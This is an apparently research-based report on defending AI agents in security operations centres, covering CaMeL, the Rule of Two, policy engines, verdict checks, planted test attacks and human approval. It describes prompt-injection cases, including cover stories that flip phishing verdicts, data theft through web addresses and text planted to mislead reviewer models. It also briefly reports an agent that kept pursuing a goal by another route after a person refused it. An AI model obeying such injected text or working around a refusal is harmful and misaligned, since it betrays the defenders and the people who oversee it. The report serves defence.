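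According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections, with comparable task performance. A good AgentDojo score proves little by itself, since MetaSecAlign's 2% came from the same benchmark. CaMeL's structure is a stronger reason to trust it, because rewording an injection does not give the reading model a tool.

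CaMeL limits what an attacker can make the agent do, but it does not make the reading model's judgement correct. For a SOC, this is the main gap. If the program asks the reading model whether an email is phishing, a cover story in the email can change the answer to "no", and the interpreter will store that answer. The policies have to treat such a verdict as untrusted data and require other evidence before the agent closes a case based on it.

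The main drawback is reduced flexibility. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program beforehand, so it can't choose the next query based on the last result. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defences based on policies or expected behaviour are hard to apply to open-ended work such as incident response. A SOC could use fixed programs for repetitive cases and leave unusual ones to analysts.

Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool. CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so a refusal can stop a program halfway, perhaps after only one of two containment steps. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking the program before it starts.

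### The Rule of Two

Separating the models takes considerable engineering. Meta offers a simpler design rule in its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), starting from the example of an assistant that reads a person's inbox and sends replies. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

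- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

A team can use the rule to spot dangerous combinations quickly. Park's support agent read strangers' tickets, had access to authentication tokens and could post public replies. Removing any one of these would have stopped the attack. Most SOC agents have to read untrusted input, so in practice the team gives up one of the other two properties. An agent that can search private mailboxes should have no way to send anything out, and an agent that can act should not have access to private data or sensitive systems.

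The diagram that accompanies the rule labels every combination of two properties "safe", but in a SOC two can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads hostile text and closes alerts can hide an attack without access to private data. One that reads hostile text and private records can write a false summary that an analyst then acts on. The rule also applies to one session at a time, but text can carry over into later sessions. If the agent saves a note about a phishing email and a later session with more permissions loads that note, the attacker's words reach an agent that was supposed to be protected from them.

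### Narrow permissions and a policy engine

Even an agent with only two of the properties can have wider permissions than its task needs. The simplest restriction is read-only access. An agent that cannot change DNS records cannot redirect a company's email, even if something it reads misleads it. But an analyst then has to make every repair, which slows containment when time is short.

Attackers can still steal data through a read-only agent, since an attack like EchoLeak can send data out through a web address without changing anything. A read-only agent therefore also needs limits on what it can read and where its output can go. Software that displays the agent's reports should not load outside images or links automatically.

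Narrow credentials limit what the agent can reach. A credential that covers one reported message and expires after an hour exposes far less than permission to read every mailbox in the system. Since database permissions usually cover whole tables, the team may have to put a small service in front of the database that returns only the records for the current case. The agent should also have its own identity, so that the logs show its actions separately from an analyst's. With narrow access, the agent may miss a second victim because it can't search the other mailboxes, so somebody else has to run that search.

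If possible, the agent should not hold credentials. Sophos, a security company, describes a tool called nono that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and has the operating system restrict the agent to a list of permitted capabilities, a restriction the model cannot override. Nono suits agents on a developer's own computer better than long-running remote ones. Other products run an agent's tool calls in isolated containers, which protect the surrounding machine but would not have stopped Park's support-ticket attack.

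Permissions control which tools an agent may use, but they rarely account for the circumstances. A policy engine can do so by checking the agent's structured proposals, such as "quarantine message 4711", against fixed rules. An engine that denies by default refuses every action that no rule explicitly allows, including actions in attacks nobody foresaw.

The engine must not rely on the agent's explanation, because a misled agent gives a convincing one. It should look up the relevant facts itself. A rule for isolating a computer might require that:

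- the computer appears in the case's original alert;
- it is not on a list of protected machines, such as mail servers;
- a detection tool other than the agent has raised a severe alert about it;
- the agent has isolated fewer than three computers in the past hour.

Limits on harmless-looking defensive actions matter too, because those actions can cause outages. An attacker who can't make the agent spread malware might still make it block a major customer's domain or isolate a hospital's booking system.

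Denying by default blocks some legitimate actions, often in unusual incidents that nobody wrote a rule for. Teams may respond by adding broad exceptions, which slowly remove the protection. The engine also cannot detect a wrong decision that its rules permit.

### A phishing-triage agent with these limits

These designs can be combined, for example in a hypothetical agent that handles emails reported by employees. Ordinary software first extracts the facts that need no interpretation, including whether the sending server was authorised to use the sender's domain, how old each linked domain is, and how many employees received the message. Two models and a policy engine do the rest of the work.

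| Part | May read | May propose | May do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model | The text and a screenshot of one reported email | Answers on a form with fixed choices, such as "asks for a password" | Nothing |
| Acting model | The completed form and the extracted facts, with labels in place of names and addresses | Quarantine, a domain block, a password reset, escalation or closure | Run approved lookups for this case |
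| Policy engine | The proposal and the facts, which it looks up itself | Nothing | Quarantine the reported message, or close a report that meets fixed conditions; refer other listed actions to an analyst and refuse everything else |

The form has no space for free text, because a summary could carry the attacker's instructions to the acting model. The reading model can still choose a wrong answer from the fixed choices, as the false claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's tests showed. The engine may therefore close a report only if three conditions are met, none of which depends on the reading model: the sender is on the team's list of known newsletters, the sending server was authorised, and every link leads to the sender's own domain.

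Different parts of the design limit different attacks. If the email contains an instruction to forward the employee's inbox, the reading model can't do so because it has no mailbox tool, and the form has no field for such a request. If the email poses as a training exercise, the reading model may mark it harmless, but the sender is not on the list, so the report goes to an analyst. If the attacker includes links to a customer's website to get the SOC to block it, the engine sends the proposed block to an analyst instead of carrying it out.

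An attacker who has taken over a listed newsletter account could still get through with a malicious page on the newsletter's own domain. An attacker could also deceive the analyst who receives the case with a well-written email. The design limits the damage to one wrongly closed report or one wrongly quarantined message that the team can release.

This design takes more of the analysts' time. In the invented SOC from the beginning, the model closed 940 alerts a day and the team had 16 hours left. Suppose 100 of those alerts are reported emails that take an analyst 20 minutes each. If the agent could close none of them, analysts would need about 33 hours a day, roughly twice what they have. If 60 met the conditions for automatic closure, the other 40 would take about 13 hours. Whether the team has enough time therefore depends on the list of newsletters, but every name added to it gives an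 attacker one more account worth taking over.

### Evidence from working SOCs

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and test systems. Pasquini and colleagues tested AIOpsShield on three demonstration applications, and the CaMeL result comes from AgentDojo. The Rule of Two is a guideline and has no success rate. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that, like CaMeL, tracks where information comes from and enforces fixed rules on its use. This does not show how well FIDES would work on a SOC's alerts.

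The best field evidence for restricted agents comes from the university SOC's Companion. Analysts used its work even though it had read-only access, but that does not show how well it would resist an attack.

Isolation is available in current agent products, but users sometimes have to enable it themselves, as in two implementations that Sophos describes. One of these is OpenClaw, whose containers are "not a perfect security boundary", according to its documentation.

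No published trial appears to compare attacks and analyst workload in a working SOC before and after it adopted these designs. A team can measure one drawback on its own cases by running a new policy engine for a few weeks in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, then counting the legitimate actions the engine would have refused.

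## How can a team check the model's work without trusting the model?

A policy engine lets through any wrong decision that its rules permit, so the team also has to check the model's conclusions without relying on the model's account of them.

Asking the model to review its own verdict does not replace an independent check. Self-review made verdicts worse in one design that Tsegai and colleagues tested. Another design, which wrote and answered checking questions, turned 132 right verdicts wrong and corrected only 25.

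### Four checks before a verdict takes effect

Ordinary software can do the first checks, starting with the evidence the model cites. For each factual claim, the model must supply an event number, a field and a value. The software fetches the event from the log store and rejects the claim if the event doesn't exist or the value differs. Pandey and Bhujang recommend a similar rule, under which a model must cite the specific fields that support a verdict of "harmless". The software should also reject claims that rest only on a field an outsider can write to, since an attacker could enter "approved by the SOC administrator" as a username.

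A claim that something did not happen has no event to cite, so the software reruns the search behind it and records the period searched, the number of matches, and whether the result was complete. AIDA, the redesigned triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, sends every search through a component that contains no language model. This component logs whether the search found matches, found none, or failed, so a failed search can't be mistaken for one that found nothing. Rerunning the model's own query repeats any mistakes in it, such as a period that is too short, so the software also needs its own standard queries for common claims.

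Next, the software checks the affected system to confirm that the agent's actions took effect. For example, if the agent reports that it isolated a computer, the software checks whether the computer's network traffic has stopped.

Finally, the software applies a stricter standard to closing an alert than to escalating it, because a wrong closure does more harm. In AIDA, escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Closing requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a sufficiently complete search. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence. AIDA made an average of 4.79 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, whereas the five ordinary designs made about the same number before either decision. In AIDA, a model applies this standard, but a team can put the minimum conditions for closing into its policy engine.

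### One verdict, checked four ways

In a hypothetical case, an alert fires because someone has set an employee's mailbox to forward all messages to an outside address. The model recommends closing the alert. According to its explanation, the employee signed in at 08:52 (event 88317) and created the forwarding rule at 09:03 (event 88402), no other account signed in from the same internet address in the past 30 days, and the agent has deleted the rule as a precaution.

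| Check | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cited events | Fetches both events and compares the account, time and type of event | Both match, but neither shows who was using the account |
| Searches | Searches 30 days of sign-ins from the address, with no limit on results | Two other accounts appear, because the model's query covered only three days |
| Actions | Reads the current forwarding rules from the mail server | The forwarding rule is still active |
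| Proof for closing | Looks for a change request or a record that the employee confirmed the change by phone | Neither exists, so the alert goes to an analyst |

A team that checked only the citations would have found little wrong, since both cited events are real. The new search shows that the attacker may have three accounts, and the mail server shows that messages are still leaving the company. Even if both checks had found nothing suspicious, the alert would have gone to an analyst, because there was no evidence that the employee had wanted the forwarding rule.

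### True citations with the decisive event left out

Suppose instead that the search finds no other accounts and the mail server confirms the deletion. The SOC's rules also accept a sign-in from a registered phone as proof that the employee was present, and event 88317 records such a sign-in. The verdict now passes every check, and everything the software checked is true. But an attacker still controls the account, having persuaded the help desk at 08:47 to register a new phone for it. The model's verdict omits that registration.

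The checks test what the model wrote, so they can miss what it left out. Such omissions were common in the DiagChain benchmark. Software can help by listing the records that the model retrieved but did not cite.

A team can also run a fixed set of searches for each type of alert, regardless of which searches the model runs. For the mailbox alert, the set would include recent password resets and newly registered devices. Fixed searches only catch omissions that somebody foresaw. Elastic, which makes security software, does something similar in its own SOC. Ordinary workflows look up the user's details and past cases before the agents start, and engineers write investigation instructions for individual detection rules.

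AIDA made a mistake of this kind in a second test scenario, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. The missed alert was for a request to one web path, made during a scan of the site's directories. AIDA's investigating agent searched for that exact path, which occurred only once, so the search returned only the original alert. A second agent reviewed this evidence, a third judged it, and all three agreed to close the alert.

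### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read all 940 closures a day, while the analysts have time for 48. PwC, a consulting firm, already sells an agent that reviews every closed ticket, and states that SOC teams usually check about 10%. In *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?*, Expel, which runs security monitoring for other companies, also promotes AI tools that review everything.

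A second model is useful as a reviewer only if it gets different alerts wrong from the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset and 42% in the other, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Buying the reviewer from another supplier may therefore help less than a team expects.

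Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of all questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

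These figures don't translate directly to triage. An alert has only two possible verdicts here, close or escalate, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The useful measure is how often the reviewer catches an attack that the first model missed. The five ordinary designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested used the same model but often missed different attacks. The best design escalated 59.6% of the attack alerts, while 88.4% were escalated by at least one of the five. A team could therefore escalate whenever any reviewer objects, but in that test this rule would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 14%. At that rate, the invented SOC would get about 140 needless escalations a day, but its analysts can handle only 108 alerts in total.

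AIDA's reviewers reduced false alarms but did not find missed attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50 and raised five false alarms. Adding the reviewer and the judge cut the false alarms to one, but AIDA still caught 50 attack alerts and used more than five times as many tokens. In the main test, the judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of which would have wrongly escalated harmless alerts.

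The reviewers saved analysts' time, but most of AIDA's advantage in catching attacks seems to come from the investigating agent. Its instructions described closing as the riskier decision and told it to try other searches when one found little. Tsegai and colleagues did not test those instructions separately.

An attacker can make shared errors more likely by planting text in a raw log that both the first model and the reviewer read. Tsegai and colleagues did not test AIDA against such text. A team can instead give the reviewer only the facts that software has extracted, without outsiders' text or the first model's reasoning, but the reviewer then can't assess the wording of a phishing email.

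When an AI reviewer disagrees with the first model, the safest response is to send the alert to a person. The reviewer's agreement shouldn't count as proof that the alert can be closed. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models, and the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A high pass rate from an AI reviewer may therefore be a poor measure of how many attacks the first model missed.

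### What 48 human reviews a day can find

If one in 200 of the model's closures is wrong and analysts review closures at random, the chance that *n* reviews find no error is 0.995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 598 reviews. At 48 reviews a day, the team needs 13 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and by then the model will have closed about 61 alerts wrongly.

That assumes analysts recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the team needs 1,197 reviews, or 25 days. Analysts should reach their own verdict before they see the model's, which they may otherwise simply accept.

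Published sampling plans have similar limits. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel checked its analysts' work at the time. Each day, Expel reviewed a random sample of 20 out of about 500 alerts. The sample passed if it had no more than four defects, such as a missed step in an investigation. If 20% of all alerts had a defect, the sample would still pass on about 63% of days. The plan can track trends in the quality of routine work, but it would rarely find a missed attack.

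Suppliers of AI triage also use sampling. Dropzone AI applies the same industrial standard as Expel, ISO 2859-1, and gives missed threats priority over false alarms, but publishes no accuracy figures. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that analysts at his company, Intezer, re-examine a random 5% of alerts. He claims a margin of error below two percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin close to two points could hide an error rate of one in 200, which is half a percentage point. He doesn't publish the share of attacks the system missed.

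Random reviews offer even less protection against an attacker who needs only one wrong closure. The 48 reviews have a 48 in 940 chance, or about 5%, of including that alert. The team can improve the odds by reviewing risky closures more often, such as those where the agent retrieved no records. Based on the totals that Tsegai and colleagues report, these alerts were about twice as likely to be attacks as other closed alerts.

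For example, software might mark 60 of the 940 closures as high-risk because the searches found nothing and the alert concerned an administrator or an important server. Analysts could review 30 of these and 18 of the other 880. This would give an attack in the high-risk group a 50% chance of review, but reduce the chance for an attack elsewhere from 5% to 2%. The team still needs the 18 ordinary reviews because they can reveal errors that nobody thought to put on the list of risks. Software should choose the reviews at random within each group, so that an attacker can't predict which closures will escape review.

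### Known-answer tests

Reviewers who check closed alerts find missed attacks slowly because few of those alerts are attacks. In a known-answer test, the team plants its own attacks so it doesn't have to wait for real ones.

Testing a SOC with simulated attacks is an older method than language models. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from LIGO, an observatory that injects artificial signals to test whether it can detect gravitational waves. The software combines recorded pieces of attacks, such as a port scan followed by a break-in, and changes the addresses to match the monitored network. It then feeds the traffic to the SOC's sensors and compares the resulting incident report with the known details of the attack.

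In the invented SOC, suppose the model normally misses 2% of planted attacks. The team plants 20 a day and raises an alarm if the model misses two or more. The table shows how often the alarm would sound at different miss rates if the tests are independent, with a stricter threshold for comparison.

| True miss rate | Days with an alarm at two misses | Days with an alarm at three misses |
|---|---|---|
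| 2% (normal) | 6% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 26% | 8% |
| 10% | 61% | 32% |
| 20% | 93% | 79% |

If the alarm sounds at two misses in a day, the team would catch a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 20% on about 93% of days, with a false alarm about once every 17 days. The team could easily take several days to notice a rise to 5%. A problem limited to one type of attack is also harder to see. If five of the 20 tests are phishing emails and only the miss rate for phishing rises from 2% to 20%, the alarm sounds on about 38% of days. The team should also add up the results for each type of attack over a longer period. An alarm is a reason to reduce the model's authority until the team finds the cause.

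The tests can take up analysts' time. If the model escalates all 20 planted attacks and analysts handle each as a normal case, the work takes nearly seven of the 16 spare hours. Software can remove a test as soon as it has recorded the model's verdict, but the team then learns nothing about its analysts. In either case, the policy engine has to block any response to a planted attack, or the agent might isolate a real computer.

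### Why the tests must look real and include hostile text

A model may handle an obvious test differently from a real alert, so Rosso and colleagues require planted attacks to fit the local addresses, software and network. The model also must not see the label that marks a test. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes a tool that labels simulated events and, by default, keeps the resulting detections out of triage dashboards, cases and automated playbooks. This protects the live SOC, but the tool therefore tests detection rules and not the model that triages their alerts.

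Past cases can also reveal the answer to a test. Elastic's agents look up how analysts closed earlier cases from the same detection rule, so if the team reuses a test, the lookup might return the correct verdict from the earlier run. The team should vary its tests and keep them out of the case history.

Elastic fixes the correct answer to a test scenario in advance by giving the supposed malware the fingerprint of the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus engines flag by design. Any model that calls the file clean, or never looks it up, is wrong. But a model may recognise such a famous fingerprint from its training data, so a team can't build all its tests this way.

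Some tests also have to contain text written to mislead the model, because results on ordinary attacks don't show whether a cover story would fool it. A team that planted only direct orders to ignore instructions would have judged Pandey and Bhujang's model safe, but false claims of authority often fooled it. The team has to test the live model, because a simulation can predict its behaviour badly. The tests should use requests that analysts actually type, because the wording of requests strongly affected the results in Nakajima's trials.

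### Results that SOCs have published

No SOC appears to have published known-answer results for a triage model in live service. Rosso and colleagues came closest to a field trial. They had 124 students work as analysts on a university SOC's real equipment, using recorded traffic. The students knew to expect at least one attack, but 14 of the 32 groups using a set-up with more irrelevant alerts reported neither of the two planted attacks. The method detected the difference between that set-up and one with fewer irrelevant alerts. No one has run the same trial with a language model as the analyst.

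Elastic reports that in its own SOC, the model's verdicts matched the analysts' reasons for closing cases 92% of the time, up from 60% before the agents received more context. Some of this agreement may come from analysts following the model, because they see its verdict before they decide and can accept it and close the case with one click. The agents also learn from the analysts' past closures, so the figure could rise even if both repeat the same mistakes. Elastic could estimate how much seeing the verdict influences analysts by hiding it in a random share of cases.

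## Which decisions should wait for a person, and when does human review fail?

When analysts can accept a model's verdict with one click, as they can at Elastic, an analyst's name on a closed case doesn't prove that anyone judged the evidence. Human checkpoints, where work stops until a person decides, also take time that a SOC may not have during an attack. A team therefore has to limit checkpoints to a few decisions and give reviewers a real chance of catching mistakes.

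### Three questions about an action

A team can place its checkpoints by asking three questions about each type of action:

- **Can the team undo it?** This includes the effects as well as the setting. Unblocking an address takes seconds, but it doesn't bring back the orders that customers couldn't place in the meantime.
- **How much does it affect?** An action may affect one laptop, a whole department or every future alert of some type.
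- **What does delay cost?** Ransomware can spread while a request waits for approval, but an open ticket does little harm if somebody will get to it.

The agent may carry out an action at once if the team can undo it and its effects are small. Any other action waits for a person to decide. If waiting would also do harm, the agent first takes a smaller, reversible step to slow the attack while a person decides on the rest.

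This rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model has been misled. A policy engine should apply the rule so that the agent can't decide which actions need approval.

| Decision | Can the team undo it? | How much does it affect? | What does delay cost? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a low-severity alert | Yes, if somebody looks again | Usually one event | Little, but the queue grows | Software, under fixed conditions; people check a sample |
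| Close a high-severity alert | The ticket yes, the attacker's gained time no | Possibly the whole network | Little | A person |
| Block an address | Yes, in seconds | One attacker, or thousands of customers who share the address | A lot during an attack | Software, for an hour and never for protected addresses; then a person |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, in minutes | One employee | A lot if malware is spreading | Software, with prompt review |
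| Disable an administrator's account | The account yes, interrupted work not always | Every system that depends on it | A lot if an attacker has it | Software ends its sessions and demands a new sign-in; a person decides whether to disable it |
| Change a detection rule | The rule yes, missed alerts only while the logs exist | Every future alert of that type | Usually little | A person |

An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but any attacker will have had more time to act while it was closed. Closing a high-severity alert therefore deserves at least as much care as isolating a computer.

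Changes to detection rules need a person's approval. If an agent narrows a rule to reduce false alarms, some attacks will no longer raise an alert, and the team will have no ticket to sample or reopen. Engineers can look for missed attacks by running the old rule over stored logs, but only as far back as the logs go. An option to "suppress similar alerts" has the same effect, so it needs the same approval.

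Changes to DNS, domain registration and certificates should wait for a person. IANS recommended human approval for all of them in response to the Ghostjacking attack.

### The case for acting without approval

Some security practitioners argue that people can no longer approve each step because attackers have automated their attacks. Patrick Duffy of Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigators, made this point to SiliconANGLE about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models: "Human teams could not launch a thousand investigations at the same time to respond."

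Approval takes time even when no attack is under way. Suppose the agent in the invented SOC must get approval for three steps on each of its 1,000 daily alerts, and an analyst needs 30 seconds to read each request. Approvals would then take 25 of the team's 36 hours a day. At night, a request may also wait much longer than 30 seconds before anyone sees it.

Waiting for a person can also mean that nobody decides at all. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day, two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace, and in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Leaving an alert unopened has the same effect as closing it without gathering any evidence. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports that many ignored alerts later became incidents. Those figures come from a survey of 250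 professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells a product that investigates every alert.

### The case for a person, whatever the model's confidence

Others argue that consequential actions need a person's approval, however confident the model is. A confidence score doesn't show whether an attacker wrote the evidence behind it. An agent that misreads one type of alert can repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and a wrong defensive action can do as much damage as an attack. People also know things that aren't in any log, such as which students run their own network tunnels. Someone must also be accountable for the decision, and Banstola and colleagues give that responsibility to the analyst who closes the ticket.

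Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute recommend sending high-impact actions to a human checkpoint regardless of the confidence score, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Help Net Security summarises their guidance in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions even for AIDA, their own much-improved system. Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed rejected language models altogether for detection and incident analysis.

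The two sides mostly have different actions in mind. Few people would want to approve every log search or let an agent rewrite a company's DNS records unsupervised. Rittenhouse and Johnson's guidance itself includes "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. The two sides disagree mainly about actions that are both urgent and far-reaching, such as disabling an administrator's account at three in the morning.

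### Contain first, review soon

In urgent cases, a SOC can take a reversible containment step immediately and have a person review it soon afterwards. Whether this is better than waiting depends on the probability *p* that the alert is a real attack. Let *L* be the extra loss from waiting for a person when the attack is real, and *D* the disruption from containing a harmless event until a person reviews it. Acting immediately is better on average when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

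Suppose that isolating a laptop needlessly wastes one hour of an employee's work, while a delay during a real attack adds 50 hours of repairs. Immediate isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. Disabling an administrator's account needlessly might interrupt a shared system and waste 200 hours of work, while a delay during a real attack adds 1,000 hours. The threshold is then 200/1,200, or about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show why a team might isolate laptops on fairly weak evidence and require stronger evidence before disabling the account. The team should estimate the probability of an attack from the detection rule's past record, because an attacker who misleads the model also distorts the model's own estimate.

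The review has to be prompt, which takes staff time. Reviewing thirty containments a day at ten minutes each would take five hours, as long as 15 of the 48 daily reviews of closed alerts. The reviewer may also leave a containment in place because releasing the computer feels riskier than doing nothing.

The team must also decide what happens if nobody reviews the action in time. A block on an address can expire, since a continuing attack will probably raise another alert. An isolated laptop should stay isolated while the software calls a second person, because an automatic release would let an attacker regain access to it by waiting.

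Quickly reversing an action doesn't undo all of its effects. A nurse may need the isolated laptop during those ten minutes, and an attacker who loses a connection learns that the SOC has noticed. The policy engine's list of protected machines and its hourly cap keep these effects small.

### How analysts respond to a wrong verdict

Both a checkpoint and a later review depend on a person who is willing to disagree with the model. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Over-reliance was also a central concern for the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study.

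The best test of this in security is Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts to test the company's phishing agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, and 56 saw its verdicts and explanations. Another 59 received the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts, but didn't know an agent was involved.

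The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible explanations. Every queue included one phishing email with a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its matches show how often analysts reached the same answers on their own.

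| Agent's verdict | Match among analysts who saw it | Match in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent called a phishing email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect. Analysts seem to have checked the "malicious" verdicts but taken less care with the "harmless" ones, where carelessness is more dangerous.

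Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent saw the supposedly malicious emails first and then a long run of harmless ones, while the control group's queue was random. Bono also told the first group, accurately, that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. Trusting one was usually reasonable, but the purpose of a review is to catch the other 5%. Telling reviewers how accurate a model is therefore doesn't make them catch its mistakes.

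Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing "harmless" verdicts and that the agent should close those emails by itself, as Microsoft's product already does. With this arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, or 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that are phishing.

In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly labelled "harmless", compared with 83% for the control group. Automatic closure would miss all of them. With an agent that finds 80% of phishing emails, Bono estimates that the combined system would find 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant after he allowed for analysts' experience, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. A team could accept automatic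 closure for most reported emails and have analysts check a random sample without seeing the verdict.

AI assistance can still make analysts better on average. In an experiment described in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with either ordinary tools or Dropzone AI's product. The AI group was 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate, according to IT Brief UK. Those averages don't show how participants coped when the tool was wrong.

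*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined how 58 non-experts used a model's advice, including wrong advice, when judging emails or network traffic. In 28 cases, participants corrected a wrong answer after the model gave correct advice. In eight, they gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, and in 14 they ignored correct advice. On the phishing task, the odds of following the model were nearly five times as high when it worded its answer confidently. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are old, but a newer model can word a wrong answer just as confidently.

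Experience may partly protect people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than the general public did. But Bono's participants were also professionals, and "harmless" verdicts still misled them. They weren't defending their own employer, which may matter, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to change the strength of the bias.

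### Too many requests

A reviewer who answers requests all day may stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to support a decision (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt might show a short command that starts a script but not what the script will do to the files.

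Frequent approval is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A SOC tool that stops asking for approval after 20 approvals in a row could treat a tired analyst's clicks as a policy decision. One interviewee in the study refused several requests, but the agent kept trying by another route. In a SOC, the policy engine should therefore respond to a refusal by blocking other ways of achieving the same effect until a person lifts the block.

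The most promising remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent showed 84% fewer permission prompts once it could act freely inside a sandbox. A SOC could similarly let an agent run pre-approved read-only searches without asking each time. This depends on correct boundaries, because a badly configured sandbox removes the prompts without containing the agent. A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, but then needs to see any later change to the plan.

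### Time pressure

Evidence that time pressure makes reviewers rely more on a model is weak. In an experiment on judging tissue samples, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured reliance on AI advice on a scale from 0 to 1. Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 judgements in each condition. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one earlier study that found more dependence under time limits and another that found less.

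*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that once participants had worked under time pressure, their performance stayed similar even after the pressure was gone. If analysts react the same way, a quiet hour after a busy one may not restore careful review. None of these experiments used security alerts, so a SOC can't use their figures.

### What the reviewer should see

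*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on screen design. In one of its examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file that contains raw invoice rows. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by learning where the file's contents came from.

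Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
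| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the relevant events | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of the last step, organising the facts around the consequence, is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

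Even the best screen let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a checkpoint can't replace narrow permissions. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. SOC analysts have more training, but they will see unsafe requests far less often and may become less alert to them.

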